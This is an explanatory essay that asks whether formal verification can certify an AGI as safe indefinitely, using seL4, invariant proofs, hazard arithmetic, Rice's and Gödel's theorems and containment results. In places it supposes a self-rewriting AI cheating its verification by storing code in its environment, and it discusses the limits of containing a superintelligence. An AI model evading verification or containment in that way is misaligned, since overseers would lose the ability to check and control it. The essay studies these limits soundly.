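# Can formal verification certify an AGI as safe indefinitely?

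## The claim, and what a formal proof about software establishes

Formal verification is a family of methods for proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model allows. A well-known formally verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4 always does what its specification requires, which was, to their knowledge, the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

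Some researchers hope that proofs could one day do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The result would be a certificate, which is a checkable statement that a given system meets a given specification under listed assumptions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no such certificate could be good enough. Because one AGI failure could be catastrophic, he argues, the certificate would have to be complete and permanent, and he thinks no verification can achieve that. People debating this claim often mix up three questions: whether a proof can cover unlimited time, whether it can cover a whole AGI, and whether it can rule out every failure in the world.

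### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy gave the fullest spoken version of the argument in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared controlling AGI, or a superintelligence that surpasses all people in all domains, to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He granted that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but doubted that anyone could write the most complex software ever made without bugs at the first attempt and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. Later he gave the standard as "a hundred percent indefinitely". He still held to it in September 2026, when he told The Great Simplification podcast that the machine must never make a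 single mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it.

Yampolskiy does not number his premises, but the Fridman interview supplies four:

1. One failure cannot be undone.
2. The guarantee must last as long as the system runs.
3. The system keeps changing while it runs.
4. Verification always leaves some residual error.

If all four hold, no verification can certify an AGI as safe indefinitely.

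The claim that one failure is final rests on a contrast with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hack can get a new password and credit card, whereas humanity cannot be replaced. Yampolskiy had already written in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that there is no partial safety where the potential impact is existential, and that people will get one chance at the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, though perhaps several at easier ones. Fridman objected that it is a long way from a model doing something unintended to a model killing billions, and that small failures along the way would give warning. Yampolskiy replied that damage grows with capability, and that developers find out what a model can do only after training it. He also expects small accidents to work like vaccines, in that after one that kills twelve people, the public would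 conclude that the technology is tolerable and carry on.

Fridman's objection does narrow the premise, however. A catastrophe cannot be undone, but most bugs are not catastrophic. Formal verification proves particular properties, and a program with hundreds of bugs may still never violate a given safety property. "Zero bugs" is therefore a stricter requirement than the argument needs. Yampolskiy's best answer is that nobody can list the fatal failures in advance, because a system smarter than its makers could cause disaster in ways they never considered.

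Because a catastrophic failure could not be undone, a safety guarantee must hold for as long as the system is capable of causing one. Yampolskiy thinks defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the cognitive gap widens and an attacker needs only one weakness. He uses "a hundred years or more" and "indefinitely" interchangeably. These requirements are equivalent for some kinds of guarantee but very different for others.

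Yampolskiy distinguishes fixed code, which engineers can verify once, from a program that keeps rewriting itself. When Fridman asked whether the second kind could be verified, he said no, because such a program could always cheat, for instance by storing parts of its code outside itself in its environment. *designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another remark of his from 2024, that each new iteration would have to be just as safe as the one before. However, he told Fridman that engineers can check small deterministic programs against their design, and the 2020 paper calls a static program for playing noughts and crosses fully controllable and safe.

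The residual error comes in part from a regress, because a program that verifies other programs must itself be verified. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) had made the same point about mathematical proofs in general. The rest of the error comes from the gap between mathematics and the physical world. Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had proposed formal proofs for AI in his early work on AI safety, but later realised they would never reach a hundred per cent. More resources might raise this to 99.9 per cent and then closer to a hundred, but he said a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem. It is unclear whether the 99.9 per cent refers to confidence that the proof is right or to the share of decisions that turn out safe, and the two have very different implications over a century.

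The strength of the conclusion depends on these premises, not on the numbers that interviewers like to quote. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as putting the chance of destruction at 99.99 per cent, with many more nines. When The Great Simplification asked about his 99 per cent figure in 2026, Yampolskiy explained that he used it to express impossibility, as he would use zero for the odds of building a perpetual motion device. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he allowed that one of his arguments might contain a mistake that other people will find. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't settle the matter either, because known physical laws forbid such machines, while an equivalent law for safety would have to come from the claims about change and residual error.

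### Testing, proof and what a proof depends on

Advocates of proof share Yampolskiy's low opinion of testing. On The Great Simplification, he gave the example of a program that schedules flights. A tester can list the awkward cases beforehand, such as a departure after the required arrival date, and try each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics. In the Fridman interview, he added that testers can rule out only the bugs they find. The seL4 project prefers proof for much the same reason, since proof can show that bugs are absent, not just that some are present. Klein and colleagues call complete formal verification the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors.

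A test shows what a program does on one input, while a formal proof covers every input at once. In the same way, the school proof that two even numbers add up to an even number covers all pairs without trying any of them.

To get that coverage, engineers need a specification and a model as well as the program. The specification states precisely what the system must always or never do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If the specification of a water tank requires only that it never overflow, a tank that runs dry can still be proved correct. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A proof about a kernel, for example, concerns an idealised processor, and it applies to a real chip only so far as the chip behaves like the ideal one.

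A proof also needs checking, which brings back the regress of verifiers. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small program can do this mechanically. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says it takes 300 lines of Python. Proof checking therefore largely avoids the problem that Yampolskiy described to Fridman as a catch-22, that anyone who wants to verify a new system must already have a proven safe one. The checker can be far simpler than the program that the proof is about, and it does not matter who or what found the proof. Many people can read 300 lines. They could still all miss the same error, so Yampolskiy is right that the doubt never reaches zero, but it no longer grows with the complexity of the system under examination.

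The checker is part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything in practice. The trusted base of seL4 is unusually well documented. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work extended the proof to the machine code itself, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, the seL4 project reports. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must still be free of tampering, run within its operating conditions and work as the formal model predicts. The proof also assumes that some assembly code is correct, including code that manages the processor's caches, as well as the code that starts the machine. The project tells readers to study these assumptions because faults can still occur there.

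### A tank that never overflows, until it does

A small example shows how a proof can cover unlimited time and the limits of its protection. A water tank starts at level 50. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and adds 5 if it is at most 90, or drains 5 otherwise. The specification is that the level never exceeds 95.

Someone watching the tank will see 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, then 90, 95, 90, 95. After a day of this the specification looks plausible, but the observations don't cover any later minute. Proving that it always holds requires an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the method Floyd's Invariant Principle, a form of induction for systems that move from state to state by fixed rules, and give the example of a reactor whose temperature never exceeds the threshold for a meltdown. Lecture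 notes from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reduce the proof to showing that the property is true in every initial state and that no permitted step leads from a state where it is true to one where it is false.

Write L for the level, and take as the property that L ≤ 95.

- At the start L = 50, and 50 ≤ 95.
- If L ≤ 90, the controller adds 5. The new level is L + 5, which is at most 95.
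- If L is above 90 but no higher than 95, the controller drains 5. The new level is L − 5, which is at most 90.

Together, the last two lines cover every level up to 95, so a step from a permitted level always ends at a permitted level. The property therefore holds after any number of steps.

Those three lines cover unlimited time. At Yampolskiy's rate of a billion decisions a second, the controller would make about three billion billion decisions in a hundred years, and the last would be covered as well as the first. Within the model, no step has even a small chance of error, so the risk doesn't accumulate.

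Some true properties fail this check. Suppose the specification required only that the level never be exactly 100. The tank satisfies this, but the check fails because the property allows a level of 105, and the next step from 105 leads to 100. The remedy is to prove a stronger property, here the limit of 95, which implies the weaker one. The CSAIL notes say that their own proofs usually needed such a strengthening.

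The tank example also illustrates what engineers mean by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it passes every safe one. A verifier that applied only the two-part check would be sound but incomplete, since it would reject the tank under the "never exactly 100" specification. One that simulated eight minutes and passed any tank still at or below 95 would be unsound, because it would pass a tank whose controller never drains it, which would have reached only 90 by then. Yampolskiy quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who expect that people verifying AI systems will have to settle for methods that are "incomplete or unsound". Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because passing an unsound verifier doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, while a sound but incomplete verifier only rejects some safe designs.

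Suppose that 5 units of water flow into the tank every minute, that the controller cannot stop them, and that the drain removes 10 units a minute when open. "Adding 5" then means keeping the drain closed, "draining 5" means opening it, and the numbers in the proof don't change. Now suppose the drain valve sticks shut. When the level reaches 95, the controller signals the drain to open, but no water leaves and the level rises to 100 over the next minute. The tank holds only 100 units, so it overflows in the minute after that.

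The proof is correct, but it applies only to a tank whose drain opens on command. Once the valve sticks, the proof no longer applies to the real tank. It also doesn't indicate how likely the valve is to stick, or when.

Engineers can choose some of what a proof depends on. They could give the controller an inlet valve that shuts off the inflow above 90, and have the open drain remove 5. If the drain then sticks shut, the level just stays at 95. The proof can cover this fault, since from any level L above 90 the new level is either L or L − 5, and both are at most 95. But the proof now assumes that the inlet valve closes. With a second inlet valve in series, it would need to assume only that the two valves never both stick open. Each redesign replaces an assumption with a more credible one, but the proof always depends on some assumption.

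New code can break an assumption, just as a worn valve can. If the controller raises its own threshold from 90 to 95, the level will go from 95 to 100 even if all the plumbing works perfectly.

A finite proof can cover unlimited time inside a model, but it establishes nothing about the real system once an assumption of the model fails. So permanence does not make Yampolskiy's demand impossible, despite the comparison with perpetual motion. It is harder to find assumptions that will stay true. The tank's assumptions fit into a sentence, but the list Yampolskiy gave for an AGI on the Lex Fridman Podcast starts with the hardware and the communication channel to the human operator, and extends to the system's whole model of the world, including people's inner states. He said he could not tell whether Fridman was happy or sad, and asked how anyone would prove things about that.

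## The arithmetic of avoiding a single failure for ever

A proof protects a real system only while its assumptions hold, so a permanent guarantee depends on how the chance of a broken assumption adds up over time. Divide the future into years, starting from year 0, and let pₜ be the chance of a catastrophic failure in year t, provided none has happened before. Engineers call this chance the hazard rate. To last two years, a system must get through one and then the other, so the chances of survival multiply. The chance of surviving n years is

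(1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ₋₁).

If the hazard is 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of surviving a century is about 99 per cent. It falls to about 37 per cent over 10,000 years and to less than 1 in 20,000 over 100,000 years. With any constant hazard above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

This arithmetic underlies Yampolskiy's remark about a billion decisions a second. For a system to have a 99 per cent chance of running at that rate for a century without a fatal error, the chance of a fatal error in each decision would have to be about 3 in 10²¹.

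### Hazards that shrink

A hazard can shrink over time, and if it shrinks fast enough, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero. If each yearly hazard is below 1, this happens exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

- If the sum is infinite, survival tends to zero. For any p, 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ, so the product of the survival chances is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, and that goes to zero as the sum grows.
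- If the sum is finite, survival stays above zero. The chance of a failure during any stretch of years is at most the sum of the hazards in that stretch. After some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving from then on is more than one half. Only finitely many years come before that, and each has a positive chance of survival.

If the hazard is 0.001 in year 0 and halves every year, then pₜ = 0.001 × 2⁻ᵗ. The yearly hazards sum to 0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.002, so the chance of never failing is about 99.8 per cent.

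A slower decline isn't enough. If the hazard is 0.001 in year 0, half of that in year 1, a third of it in year 2 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero, but very slowly. It is still 98.6 per cent after a million years, and takes more than 10³⁰⁰ years to fall to a half. A proof that failure is certain in the long run may therefore have no practical importance, and the size of the hazard over the next few thousand years matters far more than how it behaves in the limit.

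Engineers can lower a physical hazard by adding spare parts. If each extra inlet valve on the water tank cut the chance of an overflow tenfold, adding one valve a year would keep the sum of the yearly hazards finite. This holds only if the valves fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that real components tend to fail together, because they share an environment. If each year brings a one-in-a-billion chance of a flood that disables every valve, however many there are, the yearly hazard never drops below one in a billion and the sum is infinite again.

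### Yearly chances and fixed flaws

Each year there is a new chance that a valve will stick or an intruder will tamper with the hardware. But the specification either leaves out a dangerous case or it doesn't, and this doesn't change from year to year, even if nobody knows which is true. Butler and Finelli (1993) make this point about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Programs don't wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Its failures look random only because inputs from the outside world arrive in an unpredictable order.

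Uncertainty about a fixed flaw compounds differently. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent sure that a system has no fatal flaw, and think that a flawed one would have a 10 per cent chance of failing each year. The hazard in the first year is 1 in 1,000. With each year that passes without a failure, a flaw becomes less likely, and after fifty years the hazard has fallen to about 5 in a million, even though the system has not been improved. The yearly hazards add up to a finite total, and the chance of survival never falls below 99 per cent.

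| Pattern of risk | Survival over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year | 99.0% | 37% | 0 |
| Hazard of 0.001 ÷ (t + 1) | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Hazard of 0.001 × 2⁻ᵗ | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1% chance of a fixed flaw that causes failure at 10% a year | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The constant hazard and the fixed flaw are equally dangerous over a century, but the constant hazard is far more dangerous over 10,000 years. Yampolskiy uses "a hundred years" and "indefinitely" interchangeably, which is harmless when the doubt is about a specification but not when the risk is that a valve will fail.

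The meaning of his 99.9 per cent figure depends on the same distinction. If it were the share of decisions that turn out safe, a system making a billion decisions a second would make a million unsafe ones every second. If it were instead the probability that the system has no fatal flaw, the chance of such a flaw ever causing a disaster would be at most 1 in 1,000, however long the system ran.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use a probability of this second sort, the probability that a piece of software is "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however much it is used. The idea came out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code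 was free of errors, so the requirement was a chance of failure of no more than 1 in 1,000 each time it was needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim of perfection might have been credible for it.

Either system can shut the reactor down on its own. Littlewood and Rushby show that the chance of both failing is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. These chances can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the backup's whole design, not of its response to one input. Once both chances are known, a failure of the main system on a particular day is therefore no evidence about whether the backup is perfect. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be wrong, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

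For the same reason, the probability that a design is perfect does not shrink with each year of operation. If that probability is 99.99 per cent, the chance that no design fault causes a critical failure is at least 99.99 per cent over one year or a million. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, heavily analysed systems, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers.

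The probability of perfection excludes hardware failures, which could still occur in any year. If a system with a 99.99 per cent probability of perfection also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hardware failure each year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years falls back to about 37 per cent. A valid proof raises the probability of perfection but cannot take it to 100 per cent, since the specification may still be wrong.

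The probability also applies only to one fixed design. If a system rewrites itself every year, and each new version brings its own 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, the risk compounds just as a yearly hazard does. Yampolskiy asked that each iteration be just as safe as the one before, but that would not be enough. Unless a single proof could cover all future versions at once, each version would have to be safer than the last, with the risk falling fast enough that the chances of a fatal flaw add up to a finite sum.

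### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A probability of perfection below 100 per cent leaves some doubt, and that doubt can matter more than anything in the proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion, they have really calculated its chance on the condition that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The probability that anyone should care about is

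P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk from an AI system over its lifetime at 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if there were one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The true risk is about ten thousand times the proved risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Even a theorem that gave a risk of exactly zero would lower the total by only about one part in ten thousand. As Ord and colleagues note, a catastrophe can still have a positive probability when there is an argument that it is impossible.

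They developed the argument with the Large Hadron Collider in mind, since some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in spoken remarks, put probabilities in that debate at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of an error in the underlying reasoning were only one in a billion, a regulator would learn almost nothing from the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure.

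The chance of a flaw depends on the kind of argument. Ord and colleagues start from retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mechanically checked mathematical proofs should have fewer flaws, but the checker helps with only part of the argument. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. They suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple step of calculation, and a proof checker removes nearly all of these errors. It cannot correct a model that omits the sticking valve. Littlewood and Strigini made the same distinction in 1993. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs but saw no such remedy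 for a mismatch between the model and reality.

There is little data to replace these guesses. In a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The risk of disaster given a flaw is even harder to estimate. In their 1993 paper, they observed that even someone who knew a proof was wrong would not know whether the system's failure rate was very high or very low. Over unlimited time, this risk, 1 in 100 in the example, could climb towards 1, since a flaw that can cause a disaster eventually will if the triggering conditions keep recurring. The total risk would then approach, but not exceed, the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

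If the argument behind a moderate risk estimate is unsound, the true risk could be well above or below the estimate. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be much higher.

A better reply is that a second argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Full independence is hard to get, however, because two proofs about the same AGI would probably rely on the same specification. Littlewood and Rushby report that assessors of British civil nuclear systems have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about faults with a common cause, and do not credit lower figures. If the chance that both arguments share a flaw is 10⁻⁵, the risk in the example is about 10⁻⁷,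 down from 10⁻⁵ with one proof but still roughly a hundred times the figure in the theorem.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If the proof leaves a doubt of 1 in 1,000, running the system to see whether it fails would take too long to resolve it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t + t₀). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has already lasted. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy on test.

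Better than even odds require a longer failure-free run. By the same formula, 99 per cent confidence that the system will not fail in the next century requires 9,900 years of running without a failure. However long the test, the formula gives a zero probability that the system will run for ever without failing.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached similar numbers from classical statistics. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the kind of target regulators set for aircraft, and calculated how long a test would run on average before the first failure. Testing one copy would take 1,141,550 years, ten copies 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies 114 years. Stopping at the first failure is also the least reliable version of the test, with a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one.

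Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method work, because the common bugs turn up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of improvement to an experimental program and found that its testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

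An AI system may run in far more copies than an aircraft computer. Ten million copies would complete Butler and Finelli's longest test in about six weeks. But if those copies do real work, the test is already a deployment, and the failure it is meant to rule out could happen during it. The test could instead be run in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they question whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of machine-learning components in vehicles, still treats demonstration by mileage alone as infeasible for rare catastrophic events.

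Littlewood and Strigini assumed an observer who starts in complete ignorance, but an observer who has a proof starts with some evidence about the software. In 2011 they argued that proofs and good engineering practice support an estimate of the probability that software is perfect, not any particular failure rate. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experimental check of a theory of certification built on this idea. In that theory, standards justify confidence that the software has no faults, which in turn justifies a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing.

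Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst case for such a prediction that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. If the program has never failed, the worst-case chance that it will continue without failure levels off, as the period covered grows longer, at the lowest probability of perfection that the evidence allows. If it has failed even once, that chance tends to zero.

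Under their formula, testing can add only limited confidence. Suppose an assessor assigns a 90 per cent probability to the program being perfect, 9 per cent to it having some very small failure rate and 1 per cent to anything worse. A long enough test without failures will rule out the last possibility, which raises the worst-case chance of never failing from 90 to about 91 per cent. Further testing cannot raise it any higher, because no finite test can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in ten trillion years. Confidence in permanent safety therefore has to come almost entirely from the proof and the analysis around it, which can have the flaws that Ord and colleagues describe.

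Tests can still support safety claims about shorter periods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) outlines confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues. A developer deploys self-driving vehicles in stages, which limits the early risk, and the record of safe operation then supports stronger predictions about the next stage, each covering a finite period. The approach suits a technology whose early failures are survivable, and Yampolskiy denies that this is true of a superintelligence.

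### Whether anyone should demand zero risk

Taken literally, a demand for zero risk for ever would rule out every technology and institution. Governments with nuclear weapons could not meet it, and neither could laboratories that store dangerous viruses. A world that decided never to build AGI would also fail, because it would still face hazards such as asteroids. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of avoiding one for ever would be zero. Since every option fails this standard, it gives nobody a reason to choose one over another.

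Defenders of a stricter standard for AGI can answer that the acceptable probability of failure depends on how much harm a failure would do. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves serious attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. The first risk amounts to a thousand expected deaths. Similarly, the 10⁻⁵ risk in the worked example, applied to the extinction of some eight billion people, amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A risk that engineers would accept for many machines may therefore be far too high for AGI.

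This is a good argument for requiring a very small risk, but not for requiring zero. Zero would follow only if the loss counted as infinite, and then even the tiniest chance that AGI might prevent some other extinction would count as infinitely important too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people must take it seriously. To the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a large enough disaster, the paper replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. That is a fair reason to worry, but it also weakens the case for an all-or-nothing certificate. If the risk without a proof is several per cent, a proof that only reduced it to 10⁻⁵ would still be enormously valuable.

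Littlewood and Strigini thought that where the evidence cannot support a very strict requirement, people should either not deploy the system or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about tolerable risk. For AGI, that means choosing an acceptable chance of failure over the system's whole life. If it is 1 in 1,000, a certificate is arithmetically possible, provided the yearly hazards add up to a small enough total. If it is one in a billion, the certifiers would have to show that the chance of a fatal flaw in their own specification is thousands of times smaller than the lowest probability assessors will accept for shared faults in a nuclear reactor's shutdown systems.

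## What theorems say about verifying a program that does not change

The chance of a flaw in a safety proof matters only if someone can produce the proof. Several writers use theorems of logic and computability to argue that nobody could produce such a proof for an AGI, even if its code never changed. The dispute is about what these theorems imply for a particular design, not whether they are true.

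### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

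In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how the code is written, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Call a program safe if it never opens a certain floodgate, and suppose that a checker could say of every program whether it is safe. To find out whether some program T stops on input I, write this new program, in which T has no access to the floodgate:

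1. Run T on I.
2. Open the floodgate.

The new program is unsafe exactly when T stops, because only then does it reach line 2. The checker's verdict would therefore settle whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So the theorem rules out one procedure that accepts every program, always finishes and always gives the right verdict. It leaves room for a procedure that sometimes gives up, and for a proof about one program. Here is a program whose safety is easy to prove:

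1. Read the sensors, and run T on the readings for at most a million steps.
2. If T has stopped with a number from 0 to 10, set the motor to that speed.
3. Otherwise, set the motor to 0.
4. Go back to line 1.

As long as T can affect the motor only through line 2, the speed will always be between 0 and 10, however long the program runs. The proof doesn't depend on what T is, so T could be a program that nobody understands. The designer has made the proof easy by choosing where to put T. An engineer who connected the same program straight to the motor might never be able to prove anything about the speed.

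### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the floodgate argument to AI. They considered a function that decides whether a program, given the state of the world as its input, will harm humans, so that a control system could block any program that would. Replacing "open the floodgate" with "harm humans" in the two-line program shows that no such function exists for all programs. They extended this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, on inputs as complex as the world. They concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

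Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the next month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

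That last restriction may not be necessary. The seL4 kernel runs whatever applications its users install, and the proof about it still holds. Nobody can foresee everything a system will do if it can run any program, but it may still be possible to prove that it will never do one particular thing. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that deciding whether a program is harmful requires simulating it, but the invariant proof about the water tank covered infinitely many steps without simulating any of them.

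They anticipated the objection about particular programs and answered that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within such limits. They may be right, but this is a prediction about useful machines, not part of the theorem. They also say that the best anyone can hope for in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. That would be enough for a certificate that only has to meet a stated level of risk.

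They illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, which have since become a good example for both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that does more before stopping than any other machine of its size that stops. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with up to four internal states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

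The halting problem has no general solution, yet people solved it for 181 million particular machines that nobody had designed to be understood. That work produced the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, however, and the machines are tiny compared with any AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the complexity of the method needed grows without limit as the number of states rises. It would therefore be unwise to build an AGI first and look for a proof afterwards.

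### What incompleteness adds

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for all programs. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 imply that some individual safe programs have no safety proof in a given formal system. The theorems apply to systems of axioms that are consistent (they never prove a contradiction), include basic arithmetic, and have proofs a machine can check. Every such system leaves some true statements unproved, including the statement that the system is consistent.

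Suppose a program works through every possible proof in such a system and opens the floodgate only if it finds a proof of a contradiction. The program is safe because the system is consistent. But the system cannot prove that the program is safe, because that would prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but that system cannot prove the safety of a similar program that searches its own proofs.

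*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) correctly concludes that a verifier working in any adequate formal system must either fail to certify some safe designs or issue false certificates. Only false certificates are dangerous. A verifier that misses some safe designs would not certify the contradiction-hunting program, but a floodgate controller doesn't need to look for contradictions in mathematics.

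*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that incompleteness also affects designs that have been proved safe. A safety claim is a claim that something never happens, so one finite run could refute it. Suppose a system proves that a program is safe, but the program, as modelled, breaks the rule at some step. Writing out the run up to that step would give a second proof in the same system, showing that the program is unsafe, so the system would be inconsistent. A proved safety claim can therefore be false of the model only if the system is inconsistent. But the system cannot prove its own consistency, so every safety proof rests on at least one unproved assumption.

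For AGI, the possibility that a proof assistant's logic is inconsistent is a very small worry. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof that the logic of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is consistent if standard set theory with some extra axioms is. An inconsistency in that set theory would undermine a good deal of mathematics as well as the safety certificate.

### A safe system that must sometimes abstain

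A more recent theorem seems to say outright that AGI cannot be safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The result depends on how they define the three words:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
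- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, the system, A, is given a program and always outputs yes, no or an abstention on whether that program stops. They write a program that queries A about whether the program itself stops. If A outputs yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either yes or no would be wrong, so if A is safe it must abstain, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove by this reasoning that the program stops, but A cannot output yes, because the program would then run forever. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so by definition A is not an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks.

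"Safe" in this sense has little to do with harm, since a system that told only the truth could help someone build a weapon, and one that occasionally got a sum wrong might hurt nobody. The definition of AGI is also much stricter than the usual one, because a single failure on a specially built question disqualifies a system. People fail on similar questions too. Nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", though an onlooker who sees someone stay silent knows that the answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties together and could still be useful in practice. Their theorem means that a verifier that is never wrong must sometimes abstain.

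### Who checks the checker?

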